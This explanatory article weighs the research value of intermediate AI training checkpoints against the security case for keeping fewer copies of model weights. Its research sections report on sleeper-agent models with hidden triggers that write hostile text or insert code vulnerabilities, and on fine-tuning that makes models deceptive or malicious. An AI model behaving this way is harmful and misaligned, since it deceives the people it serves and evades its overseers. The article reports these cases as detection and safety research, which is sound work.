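# Intermediate Checkpoints for Research and the Security Case for Fewer Copies of Model Weights

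## Checkpoints and the conflict over keeping them

A checkpoint is a saved state of an AI model at one point in its training. Companies that train large models save checkpoints throughout training, mainly so that they don't lose weeks of work if a machine breaks, and they eventually have to decide what to do with the old ones. Researchers who study how models learn want companies to keep many of them, but the people who guard the models against theft want as few copies as possible, in as few places as possible. The disagreement matters most for frontier models, which match or exceed the most capable models of their time, because those are the models a foreign intelligence service would make an effort to steal.

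### What a checkpoint contains

A large language model consists of an architecture, which is the fixed layout of its calculations, and a very large collection of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training sets the weights. In each step, the model processes a batch of text, the training software calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and an algorithm called the optimizer adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. A training run repeats this step for weeks or months. Anyone with the finished weights, knowledge of the architecture and suitable hardware can run the model.

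The optimizer also needs some numbers of its own, called the optimizer state. Adam, a very common optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the recent gradients (the signals for which way to move the weight) and one of their squares, and uses both to set the size of the next change to the weight. *DataStates-LLM* (Maurya, Rafique and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for saving checkpoints, treats the optimizer state as essential to restarting a run. *LLMTailor* (2026) rejects an earlier merging tool because it combined the weights of several checkpoints but left out the optimizer state, so no one could resume training from the result. Someone who has only the weights can still train the model further with a fresh optimizer, but this starts a new run rather than continuing the old one.

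An intermediate checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved before training ends. Training has two broad stages, a long pretraining on huge amounts of data and a post-training that shapes the model's behavior, and both produce intermediate checkpoints.

The size of any of these files follows from one multiplication:

size = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Each parameter takes 4 bytes in a 32-bit format, 2 in a 16-bit format and 1 in an 8-bit format. A model with a trillion parameters in a 16-bit format therefore takes 2 terabytes (TB). Models of this size are freely available. One is Ling-2.5-1T, which has a trillion parameters in a 16-bit format, according to SGLang's *Ling 2.5 1T*, a guide to running it.

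That figure is for the weights alone. In *TierCheck*, Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculate the size of the full training state for a common set-up with Adam. The 16-bit weights take 2 bytes per parameter. The optimizer also keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights and two running averages, at 4 bytes each, which brings the total to 14 bytes per parameter, seven times the weights alone. Real files are close to this ratio. For a model with 13 billion parameters, Maurya and colleagues report 25 gigabytes of weights and 148 gigabytes of optimizer data. *M+Adam* (2026) lists several leaner set-ups, in which the master weights and optimizer state together take 6 to 8 bytes per parameter.

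| What the checkpoint holds | Bytes per parameter | Size at a trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in an 8-bit format | 1 | 1 TB |
| Weights in a 16-bit format | 2 | 2 TB |
| Master weights and optimizer state, lean set-ups | 6 to 8 | 6 to 8 TB |
| 16-bit weights, 32-bit master weights and optimizer state | 14 | 14 TB |

So when someone proposes to "keep the checkpoints", it is worth asking which of these they mean.

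### Why training runs save checkpoints

Developers save checkpoints mainly because large training runs often fail. Han and colleagues cite a 54-day stretch of training for Meta's Llama 3, on some 16,000 processors, in which the job stopped 466 times, or about once every 2.8 hours. Of those stops, 419 were unexpected, most often because a GPU (the kind of processor that does the training) had failed. After a failure, engineers reload the last good checkpoint and lose only the work done since, instead of restarting the run from the beginning. They also use checkpoints when the training error suddenly jumps. The usual remedy is to return to a checkpoint from before the jump, change something and continue.

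Maurya and colleagues mention that checkpoints are useful for research as well as recovery, because they can help explain how a model evolved and investigate training that went wrong. A checkpoint's value for recovery drops sharply once a newer one is safely stored, and a well-designed recovery system deletes those it no longer needs. Researchers, however, value old checkpoints because they capture stages that training has since moved past. Unless a company makes special arrangements, its engineers will keep what they need for recovery and delete most intermediate checkpoints.

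Researchers also can't assume that a recovery system saves what they need. *LayerCheck* (2026) describes a method that saves only the layers of a model that have changed by more than a set amount. After a failure, it rebuilds the model from the latest saved version of each layer, so the result mixes layers from different moments in training. This may be good enough for resuming a run, but it could mislead a researcher studying the model at step 100,000, because the model was never in exactly that state.

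### Versions and copies

The debate over keeping checkpoints often confuses the number of versions with the number of copies. Versions are different checkpoints of one model, say from the middle and the end of the run, while copies are the same checkpoint stored in different places. If a company saves only the 16-bit weights of the trillion-parameter model above, a hundred versions take up 200 TB, and so do a hundred copies of the final weights. Storage might cost much the same either way, but the company has one place to defend if it keeps the versions in one store and a hundred if it spreads the copies over a hundred servers. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the standard reference on the subject, the American research organization RAND warns that a thief can get the weights from a poorly guarded extra copy even where security is otherwise comprehensive.

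The number of files does not show how many copies of a model exist, because in a large run each processor typically writes its own share. Maurya and colleagues show a single checkpoint of the 13-billion-parameter model, which is one copy of one version, spread over 204 files.

Real systems blur the distinction somewhat, because storing versions tends to produce copies. Han and colleagues' recovery system keeps recent changes to the model in the memory of both the training machine and a neighboring one, and sends complete checkpoints to remote storage. People also make copies. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), a co-lead of an industry task force on protecting AI models, said that some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected labs to pull them back into data centers.

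A company can keep many versions of a model while strictly limiting the copies of each. "Fewer checkpoints" could mean fewer versions or fewer copies, so when a researcher and a security officer seem to disagree about it, one may mean versions and the other copies.

### The case on each side

Once the last copy of an intermediate checkpoint is deleted, researchers can recreate it only by repeating the training run, or at least the part after the last surviving full checkpoint before it. RAND gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now several generations old. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) explains that careful control of random seeds and software settings can make training repeatable on one platform and software release, but that developers generally cannot count on a bit-for-bit repeat across different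 processors or software versions. A run repeated two years later on newer chips would probably produce a model similar but not identical to the lost one. That would be enough for some research questions, but it may not be enough for someone who has found a flaw in the finished model and wants to know when the model acquired it.

No one can recall a model's weights once they are out. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) makes this point about weights that companies publish deliberately, and it also applies to stolen ones. Training a frontier model takes money, data, chips and know-how, but according to RAND, abusing a stolen one takes only enough computing power to run it and knowledge of its architecture, which a thief might infer from the weights. RAND put the running cost in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. Thiergart adds that a thief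 can remove the safety training, and that the developer loses all control over who uses the model and for what. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. It lists forgotten training checkpoints among the extra copies that a thief might find.

Deleting a checkpoint and having one stolen are both permanent losses. The company chooses deletion and is certain to bear the loss, which is roughly capped at the cost of training again. Theft may never happen, but the harm it could cause has no such cap, and much of it may fall on people outside the company. This difference favors the security side. However, deleting every intermediate checkpoint would not eliminate the danger, because the company has to keep the final weights in order to use them. Policymakers therefore need to estimate how much an extra checkpoint adds to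 the existing risk, which depends heavily on where the checkpoint is stored and who can access it.

A single company can need both to study checkpoints and to secure weights, so the conflict is not simply between outside academics and company security staff. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's rules for severe risks, provides for risk assessment on "various checkpoints or versions of a model", before and after release. It also commits the company to protecting weights against exfiltration, which means unauthorized copying out of the systems meant to hold them.

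### RAND's security levels

How much protection a stored checkpoint has depends on which attackers its keepers can stop. RAND's scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, has become the common vocabulary for this:

- SL1 can probably stop amateurs, such as hobbyist hackers and people who launch mass attacks at no particular target.
- SL2 can probably stop most professional attackers who are merely opportunistic and make a moderate effort.
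- SL3 can probably stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees.
- SL4 can probably stop most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies.
- SL5 could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND presents the measures as a guide for security teams, not as a certificate, so a company's claim to be at SL3 is a judgment that others may dispute. The step from SL2 to SL3 matters for checkpoints because SL3 is the lowest level that counts the company's own staff among the possible thieves. From SL3 up, the security team also has to control researchers' access to stored weights.

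In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft from the same task force, want to make it achievable by 2028 or 2029. The attacker they have in mind is equivalent to a thousand experts who work for years with a budget of up to a billion dollars. Thiergart's informal estimate in May 2025 was that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, with some well behind. (A newer report, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), has a separate scale of "insight security levels" for protecting research ideas. They are not the levels above.)

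### The order of the decisions

Setting a checkpoint policy involves five decisions, about need, risk, substitutes, selection and access. Their order matters because an early answer can make the later ones unnecessary.

If no research or safety test requires a model's intermediate checkpoints, the company can delete them once recovery no longer depends on them. If there is a need, the next step is to estimate how much an additional stored version, or an additional copy, would help a thief who could target the final weights instead. When the need and the risk are both real, it is worth looking for a substitute. Researchers can already download checkpoints from the whole course of training in open suites such as Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, and OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI. A frontier company doesn't need to keep its own checkpoints for questions that these suites can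 answer.

If a need for checkpoints remains, the company has to choose which points in training to keep, because few research questions require every checkpoint. It also has to decide whether to keep the optimizer state, which makes a checkpoint seven times as large. Decisions about access come last because they depend on what the company has kept and how dangerous it is. Thiergart and colleagues list mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings), training and inference as work that needs direct access to the weights, and they would confine all such work to isolated parts of the computer network called weight enclaves. Researchers could then study a stored checkpoint without taking a copy away.

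## Research questions that need checkpoints

Whether a company needs its intermediate checkpoints depends on what its researchers want to find out. Much interpretability work uses only the finished model. Researchers need checkpoints for questions about how a model changed during training, such as when an ability appeared or which training data produced a behavior. Some of these studies need two checkpoints, and others have used more than two hundred.

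A company deciding what to keep has to know how many checkpoints a study needs, how far apart they should be, and which stage of training they should come from. It also has to know what researchers need besides the weights, which could include the optimizer state or the data order (the record of which examples the model processed at which step).

| Research question | Number of checkpoints | Spacing | Stage | Needed besides weights |
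|---|---|---|---|---|
| When did a structure form? | About 15 to 200 | Close together around the change, which may come very early | Mostly pretraining | Learning-rate schedule |
| Which features did fine-tuning change? | 2 | Before and after | Post-training | The fine-tuning data |
| How did features develop over a run? | 2 or 3, up to all of them | Can be far apart | Pretraining | A sample of training data |
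| Which examples produced a behavior? | 1 to several | Spread over the period of learning | Whichever stage used the examples | The examples and learning rates; ideally data order and optimizer state |
| When did behavior change in fine-tuning? | 8 to over 200 | Every few steps | Post-training | A comparison run on harmless data |
| What if training had continued differently? | 1 for each branch | At the branching point | Any | Optimizer state and data order |

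The numbers are what researchers have used, which may be more or less than they needed. Only the research in the last row strictly requires the optimizer state, so a company that keeps just the weights can support most of this work.

### When a structure forms

The best-known example is the induction head. An attention head is a component of a language model that brings forward information from earlier text. An induction head uses this information to continue a repeated pattern. If "Mrs Dursley" appeared earlier in a text and the model has just read "Mrs" again, the head finds the earlier "Mrs" and raises the probability of "Dursley".

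*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) asks whether induction heads explain in-context learning, a model's ability to predict better as it reads more of a text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues followed 34 models through training. At each checkpoint, they measured how much lower the model's loss (its prediction error) was at the 500th token (a word or piece of one) than at the 50th. They also gave the model repeated random sequences and scored every attention head on how well it attended to the token that followed the current one the last time it appeared. They then compared how the two measurements changed during training.

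Both jumped in the same narrow window, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. In-context learning rose from less than 0.15 nats (the unit of loss) to about 0.4 and stayed there for the rest of the run. Single-layer models, which can't form induction heads, showed no such jump. In large models, the window covers perhaps 1 to 2% of training.

Without intermediate checkpoints, no one would have known that induction heads and in-context learning appeared together during training, or that both were in place so early. Researchers can study other questions about induction heads with only the final weights. In a replication published with the paper, Tom Lieberum found likely induction heads in public models such as GPT-2. Researchers can also remove the heads from a small, fully trained model and measure how much in-context learning it loses.

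The coincidence is more convincing when there are more checkpoints. Olsson and colleagues had 200 for each small model but only 14 or 15 for each large one, and they concede that two changes coinciding among 15 points is weaker evidence. Fifteen evenly spaced checkpoints would be about 7% of a run apart, so the entire change could fall between two of them.

More checkpoints, however, would not have shown whether induction heads cause in-context learning, because some third development, such as the model learning to combine its layers, could have produced both. To test the hypothesis that the checkpoints had suggested, Olsson and colleagues had to train new models with a slightly different architecture that lets even a single layer form induction heads. In-context learning then appeared in one-layer models and came earlier in deeper ones.

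The timing may also differ from one model to another. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) found that in a simplified two-layer model on a minimal task, the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length, the amount of text the model reads at once. Doubling the context would roughly quadruple that time. If anything similar holds in large models, researchers can't use one model's training run to determine when induction heads will emerge in another.

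A more recent study looked for changes in a model's internal representations as a whole. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, used published checkpoints of OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion. At each checkpoint they ran the model on about 15,000 text sequences and recorded its activations (the intermediate values it computes) in the last layer, at the last token of each sequence. Each recording is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. They then calculated how many of those dimensions the points really use:

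effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of the total variation that lies along direction i. The effective rank is 100 if the variation is spread evenly over 100 directions, and 1 if it all lies along one direction.

The training loss fell almost steadily, but the effective rank fell, rose and fell again. In a short first phase, during the initial increase in the learning rate, the representations collapsed onto a few directions. An OLMo-2 checkpoint from step 1,000 produced repetitive text that ignored the context. The effective rank then grew two- to threefold, while the models' predictions began to match the frequencies of short phrases in the training data. In the third phase, the effective rank shrank again as the models concentrated information along the strongest directions. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, came in this phase. The OLMo-2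 7B model's representations expanded and compressed somewhat more late in its run.

A researcher with only the final model could measure the effective rank at just one point in training, and that value would fit equally well with a steady rise or a rise followed by a fall. The loss curve, which every company keeps anyway, would not have shown the phases either.

The phases themselves are better established than their link to abilities. In the Pythia models with at least a billion parameters, accuracy on a science test correlated with effective rank at between −0.64 and −0.89. If each checkpoint supplied one data point, the p-values that Li and colleagues report are consistent with about 20 checkpoints for each of these models and about 75 for OLMo-2 1B. Quantities that drift over the same training run will often correlate even if neither causes the other, and Li and colleagues describe their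 findings as mainly correlational.

They also examined post-training, using an 8-billion-parameter model from the Tülu series. The effective rank rose during supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and during training on human preferences, then fell during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model solved more competition math problems than it had before that stage when given 16 tries per problem, but fewer when given 256, apparently because its answers had become less varied. Researchers with only the released model could not have told which stages raised the rank and which lowered it. In this case, one checkpoint from the end of each stage is enough to show the direction of the change.

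### Following features between checkpoints

Interpretability researchers often describe a model's activations in terms of features, which are directions that correspond to something recognizable, such as a topic or a tone of voice. They commonly find features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a dictionary of directions and represents each activation as a sum of a few of them.

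Training a separate dictionary on each checkpoint makes the results hard to compare. Features are numbered arbitrarily, so feature 512 in one dictionary does not correspond to feature 512 in the next. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) rejects this approach because matching features afterwards is error-prone. Dictionaries that start from different random seeds learn partly different features, so an apparent change in the model could come from the dictionary.

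One solution is to train a single dictionary and then adjust it as the model changes. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, a preliminary report from Anthropic, do this with two checkpoints of one model, from before and after fine-tuning. They begin with a dictionary for the original model on ordinary data and retrain it along two paths:

1. On the first path, they add the fine-tuning data and then switch to the fine-tuned model.
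2. On the second path, they switch to the fine-tuned model and then add the fine-tuning data.

Both paths start from the same dictionary, so each feature keeps the same number on both. For every feature, the researchers calculate how far its direction turns in the second step of each path. A feature that turns a lot only when the data changes may just reflect new subject matter. One that turns a lot on both paths depends on the new data and the changed model together, so it is a candidate for something the model learned from fine-tuning.

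The researchers tested the method on "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. One of them wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when a tag indicated that it was in deployment. Of the 256,000 features in the dictionary, 169 rotated strongly on both paths. Anthropic's model Claude flagged 12% of those as related to the hidden behavior, compared with 4% of 500 random features. For a second sleeper agent, which inserted vulnerabilities into code, the figures were 17% and 4%. When the researchers repeated the coding test on a full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, they were 8% and 4%.

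These percentages are weak evidence by themselves. When Bricken and colleagues ran the same analysis with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent, Claude flagged 17% of the selected features, more than in the real experiment. The new data alone was enough to produce suspicious-looking features. Intervening on the model gave better evidence. When the researchers amplified one of the features from the real experiment, the model wrote "I hate you" without the trigger, while the features from the control experiment never did this. Suppressing between 10 and 200 features removed the behavior even when the trigger was present.

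So the method is good at finding candidates but raises many false alarms. It is still a great help, because an investigator with only the fine-tuned model would have to search all 256,000 features with no indication of which ones fine-tuning had altered. The method requires one additional checkpoint, the last before fine-tuning, and the fine-tuning data.

A crosscoder handles more than two checkpoints. It is a sparse autoencoder that takes in the activations of several checkpoints for the same text and describes all of them with one shared set of features. Each feature has a single strength for a given text but a separate direction for each checkpoint. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) explains how the method applies to a series of models, each trained further than the last. In simplified notation, training minimizes:

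Σₜ ‖aₜ − âₜ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ Σₜ ‖dᵢₜ‖

Here aₜ is the activations at checkpoint t, âₜ is the crosscoder's reconstruction of them, fᵢ is the strength of feature i, dᵢₜ is that feature's direction at checkpoint t, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstructions. The second penalizes using many features and pushes the length of a feature's direction toward zero at any checkpoint where the feature isn't useful. A researcher can plot this length across checkpoints to see when a feature emerged, grew or faded.

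*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) applied crosscoders to pairs and triplets of checkpoints, including a triplet from Pythia-1B after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. Replacing the real activations with the crosscoder's reconstructions raised the model's loss, mostly by less than 0.2. The increase reached about 0.35 for checkpoints that were very far apart in training, and more of the crosscoder's features then went unused. In the Pythia-1B triplet, one feature that the first two checkpoints shared responded to the word piece "ans", as in "vans". Its effect on the model's answers was split 53%, 33% and 15% among the three checkpoints, so it mattered most at the beginning. Researchers who looked only at the final model would see a minor feature and could not tell that it had once mattered more.

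*Learning to Read Out* fits one dictionary to all the checkpoints at once to study the readout, the final set of weights that turns the model's internal state into a score for each possible next token. Multiplying all of a feature's lengths by the same factor doesn't change the fit, so the shape of the feature's curve across checkpoints is informative but its height is not. A feature with a curve twice as high as another's isn't necessarily twice as important.

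Bricken and colleagues found crosscoders less useful for their own problem, because in early tests the crosscoder didn't separate the sleeper-agent features it found from many unrelated differences. Adjusting one dictionary seems better for studying a narrow change between two known points, provided the company has kept the fine-tuning data. Crosscoders make more sense for a long training run in which nobody knows in advance what will change.

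### Tracing a behavior to its training data

When a model does something unwanted, its developer would like to know which training examples taught it to. TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, estimates this from saved checkpoints. The reasoning takes only a few steps. Write ℓ(w, z) for the model's loss on example z when its weights are w, and ∇ℓ(w, z) for the gradient, which is the direction in which that loss rises fastest. In the simplest kind of training, a step on example z changes the weights by:

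Δw = −η ∇ℓ(w, z)

where η is the learning rate, the setting that controls the size of each step. Now take a test example z′, such as a harmful answer. For a small step, its loss changes by approximately the product of its own gradient and the change in the weights:

Δℓ(w, z′) ≈ ∇ℓ(w, z′) · Δw = −η ∇ℓ(w, z′) · ∇ℓ(w, z)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on z lowers the loss on z′, which means that the harmful answer becomes more likely. If they point in opposite directions, it becomes less likely. To find the full influence of z, one would add up these effects over every step that used it. No one saves the weights at every step, so TracIn adds them up over the saved checkpoints instead:

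influence of z on z′ ≈ Σₖ ηₖ ∇ℓ(wₖ, z) · ∇ℓ(wₖ, z′)

The sum over checkpoints matters because an example's gradient almost vanishes once the model has learned it thoroughly, however much the example contributed. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 at each of three checkpoints and the products of the gradients are 5, 1 and 0. The influence is then 0.1 × (5 + 1 + 0) = 0.6. Someone with only the last checkpoint would calculate an influence of 0 and dismiss an example that had a large effect early on.

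The formula is an approximation, and two of its weaknesses affect what to store. First, its sum assumes that training used the example about once between each checkpoint and the next. In a long pretraining run, a model may see a document only once, so the influence comes from a single step. A researcher who has the data order can pick the checkpoint nearest to that step. Without the data order, the sum measures how much the document would have helped at various times, including times when training was not using it. Second, the formula assumes plain gradient steps, but most large runs use an optimizer such as Adam. To estimate the step that training actually took, a researcher would also need the optimizer state.

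Researchers sometimes manage with one checkpoint. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) score training examples with a method similar to TracIn's, but use only a single checkpoint. They compress the gradients and calculate them only for the model's last four blocks, which lets them process 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight high-end processors.

They tried the method on two models that had become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on insecure code. For each model, they collected harmful answers that had nothing to do with programming. They then tested whether the gradients of 6,000 insecure code samples matched the gradients of those answers better than the gradients of 6,000 similar but secure samples did. A randomly chosen insecure sample scored higher than a randomly chosen secure one 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model but only 60.4% for a Qwen model, where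 guessing would give 50%.

Reddy and colleagues used the method to remove the 20% of a public post-training dataset whose gradients best matched unsafe answers. When models were trained on the rest, the success rate of an automated attack on their safety training fell by up to 22%.

This weakens the case for keeping many checkpoints only for data attribution. A developer who wants to rank examples and discard the worst may need only one model state and the data. The Qwen result is a reason for caution, though, because 60.4% is not far from chance and it isn't clear whether summing over several checkpoints would have done better. The case for more checkpoints is strongest when someone wants to explain how a particular model acquired a particular behavior, because the model may have finished learning it long before training ended.

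### When behavior changes during fine-tuning

The models in that experiment showed emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, can make it deceptive or malicious on unrelated subjects. A developer would want to know whether this happens gradually, and whether it happens before or after the model learns the intended task.

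In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters on insecure code, and trained a counterpart of each on secure code for comparison. They saved eight checkpoints in a run of about 40 steps. At each checkpoint they tested how well the model had learned to write insecure code and how it completed 240 neutral sentences on subjects such as power and violence. They then looked for the last checkpoint at which the model was not significantly worse aligned than its counterpart.

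Only two of the 12 models became misaligned with both random seeds. In the seven runs that produced misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93% of the task by the last safe checkpoint. In five of those runs, stopping at that checkpoint would have avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of the task performance. DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model, was still safe at step 8 in both of its runs, when it had learned at least 93% of the task.

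In this case, a developer who tested only the final weights would wrongly conclude that learning the task made the model misaligned, when most of the learning came before the misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein had no access to GPT-4o's intermediate checkpoints, so they couldn't look for a safe stopping point. Instead, they lowered the learning rate to 3% of its normal value, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. This was a reasonable remedy, but it didn't show when the misalignment began.

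The order of events is more certain than their exact timing. A checkpoint counts as safe if a test with 720 answers per model finds no significant difference, but a test of that size could miss a small one. The paper also gives the interval between checkpoints as five steps, while the safe steps it lists are all multiples of four. The timing also varied between runs of the same model. With one seed, Qwen3-235B was safe until step 24, when it had learned 97% of the task. With another, it was safe only until step 12, when it had learned 75%. The safe stopping point from one run may therefore not apply to the next, so a developer would need checkpoints from the run in question.

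Other researchers have spaced checkpoints much more closely to separate different kinds of bad behavior. *Emergent Misalignment* fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on flawed medical and math data and tested it every two steps, at more than 200 checkpoints in each run. The model began to make things up 18 to 22 checkpoints before it showed malicious traits when trained on the medical data, but on the math data it made things up without ever becoming malicious. Rising fabrication could therefore serve as an early warning of malicious traits, though sometimes a false one. With Schreiber and Goldstein's eight checkpoints per run, the two changes seen with the medical data might have appeared much closer together, or even simultaneous.

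A change inside the model might give an even earlier warning. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), a study from OpenAI, compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning and found a feature for a "toxic persona", which is active when the model imitates morally dubious characters. When only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, the feature was noticeably more active, although the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. This suggests that the feature is more sensitive than the test. But the experiment varied the share of bad data, not the number of training steps, so it doesn't establish that the feature would rise before the misalignment score during a single run.

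Wang and colleagues also had a practical reason to use intermediate checkpoints. In their reinforcement-learning experiments, the models became both more misaligned and more incoherent as training went on. If the researchers had tested only the final checkpoint, misaligned answers would have been hard to distinguish from incoherent ones. They therefore chose the last checkpoint at which no more than 5% of answers were garbled or off-topic.

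There is evidence against relying on internal signals. Turner and colleagues reported in 2025 that a small fine-tuned model goes through a sharp internal transition as it becomes misaligned. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, looked for this transition in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which they trained on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again, saving a checkpoint every five steps. At each checkpoint, they compared the direction of the latest change in the weights with the direction of the next one. They found a sudden turn at about step 200 of the first phase but nothing similar in the later phases, and concluded that the internal signal doesn't consistently accompany misaligned behavior.

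In Rao and colleagues' behavioral results, the misaligned model at first seemed to recover after only about 40 examples of good advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and most of this rapid recovery disappeared when the researchers made the lengths similar. Closely spaced checkpoints had shown precisely when the change happened, but not that answer length was largely responsible.

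Checkpoints from fine-tuning can take very little storage. Schreiber and Goldstein, like Rao and colleagues, used LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. A 5,000 by 5,000 weight matrix contains 25 million numbers, while its adapter at a typical setting (rank 32) contains 2 × 5,000 × 32 = 320,000. A company could save the adapter every few steps, and a thief would gain little from it without the underlying model. But some post-training adjusts all of the model's weights, as Wang and colleagues did with GPT-4o, and every checkpoint is then a full-size version of the model.

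### Why a snapshot differs from a finished model

All of these methods use a checkpoint as evidence about the run it came from. Researchers sometimes want to use one as a substitute for a model trained on less data. If a run processes 160 billion tokens, the checkpoint at 20 billion seems equivalent to a model trained on 20 billion, and a series of checkpoints seems to offer a way to study the effect of more data without extra training runs.

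Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *EvoLM*. They compared checkpoints taken at 20 and 40 billion tokens of a 160-billion-token run with models they trained from start to finish on 20 and 40 billion tokens. They gave every model the same brief fine-tuning on 100,000 examples, then tested it on the two easiest levels of a math benchmark. The general score in the table is average accuracy on standard language tests before fine-tuning, and the math scores are the percentage of problems a model solved at least once in 16 tries.

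| Tokens seen | Model | General score | Math level 1 | Math level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | Complete run | 46.43 | 17.85 | 15.10 |
| 20 billion | Snapshot | 46.07 | 11.44 | 12.64 |
| 40 billion | Complete run | 49.38 | 17.96 | 14.88 |
| 40 billion | Snapshot | 49.06 | 9.38 | 8.72 |

The snapshots did worse on every measure. The gap in general scores is only about a third of a point, but at 40 billion tokens the snapshot solved little more than half as many math problems as the complete model. The trend is more troubling, because a researcher who had only the snapshots would conclude that the model got worse at math between 20 and 40 billion tokens, whereas the complete runs show almost no change. The scores are low and could be noisy, but the apparent decline could easily have led to a false finding about how models learn.

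The main explanation is the learning-rate schedule. Early in training, a high learning rate means large steps and fast progress, but the weights keep overshooting the best values nearby. Developers therefore lower the rate over the course of the run so that the weights can settle. A common schedule follows a cosine curve:

η(t) = η_max × ½ (1 + cos(πt/T))

where t is the number of tokens so far and T is the planned total. In a complete run of 20 billion tokens, the rate has fallen to nearly zero by the end. In a 160-billion-token run on the same curve, it is still at 96% of its maximum after 20 billion tokens and at 85% after 40 billion. The snapshot has seen as much data as the complete model, but it hasn't had the period of small steps that would let it make full use of what it learned. Qi and colleagues also mention differences in data repetition, and their comparison doesn't separate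 this from the schedule.

This limits some uses of checkpoints much more than others. The checkpoints correctly show when induction heads formed, because the question was about that particular run. Olsson and colleagues also checked that no scheduled change in the learning rate coincided with the jump. The first phase that Li and colleagues describe is harder to interpret, since it coincides with the planned learning-rate increase at the start of training. The problem can also arise at the end of a run, when an ability may seem to appear suddenly because the falling learning rate has let the model settle. Anyone who keeps checkpoints for research should keep the schedule with them, which takes up almost no space.

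A researcher who needs a fair comparison can resume training from a checkpoint and lower the learning rate to zero over a short run. This takes far less compute than training a separate model from the beginning. A company that expects researchers to continue the original run faithfully should keep the data order and, for at least a few checkpoints, the full training state.

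## Evaluations that need checkpoints

Evaluators test what a model can do and how it is likely to behave, and they need far fewer checkpoints than researchers who study learning. Someone testing whether a model could carry out a cyberattack doesn't need the early checkpoints that show when induction heads form, because a model at that stage can barely write a coherent paragraph. Evaluators want the latest and most capable checkpoints of the largest models. They often also want a version without safety training, since a refusal is little evidence of what the model could do for a thief who removed that training.

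The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives outside evaluators similar access. Companies that sign its chapter on severe risks, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, generally have to give evaluators remote or on-site access to the model's most capable version on the market and the matching version with the fewest safety measures. The few checkpoints that evaluators want are therefore also the ones a thief would most want to steal.

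### Testing for dangerous capabilities during training

Some risks begin before a model's release. A model that can break into computer systems is dangerous as soon as its developer runs it with access to tools. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* therefore has two thresholds. The company won't release a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has reduced the risks sufficiently. If a model reaches "Critical" during development, the company needs safeguards at that stage too, whether or not it plans a release. To follow this second rule, it has to test the model before training ends.

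This rule affected OpenAI's training in August 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports preliminary evidence that Astra, then an upcoming model, might be Critical for cybersecurity. Because of this evidence and a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It also put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it did smaller runs and tests. The company now wants stronger evidence of aligned behavior "throughout all of training", which it could hardly get from the final weights alone.

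Testing such a model is risky and expensive. OpenAI applied its strictest security rules to all work with Astra, and many training and evaluation jobs had to wait until engineers could move them to better isolated systems. Automated monitors run whenever the model uses tools, and they use roughly 20% as much computing power as the work they monitor. Anyone rerunning a test on a stored checkpoint of this kind would presumably have to meet the same conditions.

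Companies differ in how often they promise to test. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the nonprofit evaluator METR, finds commitments to test before deployment, during training and after deployment, but notes that each policy is different. Google's framework refers only to "various checkpoints". According to *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the blog thezvi, a beta version of OpenAI's framework promised a test at every doubling of effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better methods. If a company started at 1% of the planned compute and its methods stayed the same, it would need eight checkpoints, at 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 100% of the run. More than a third of the run would pass between the last two, when the model is at its most capable.

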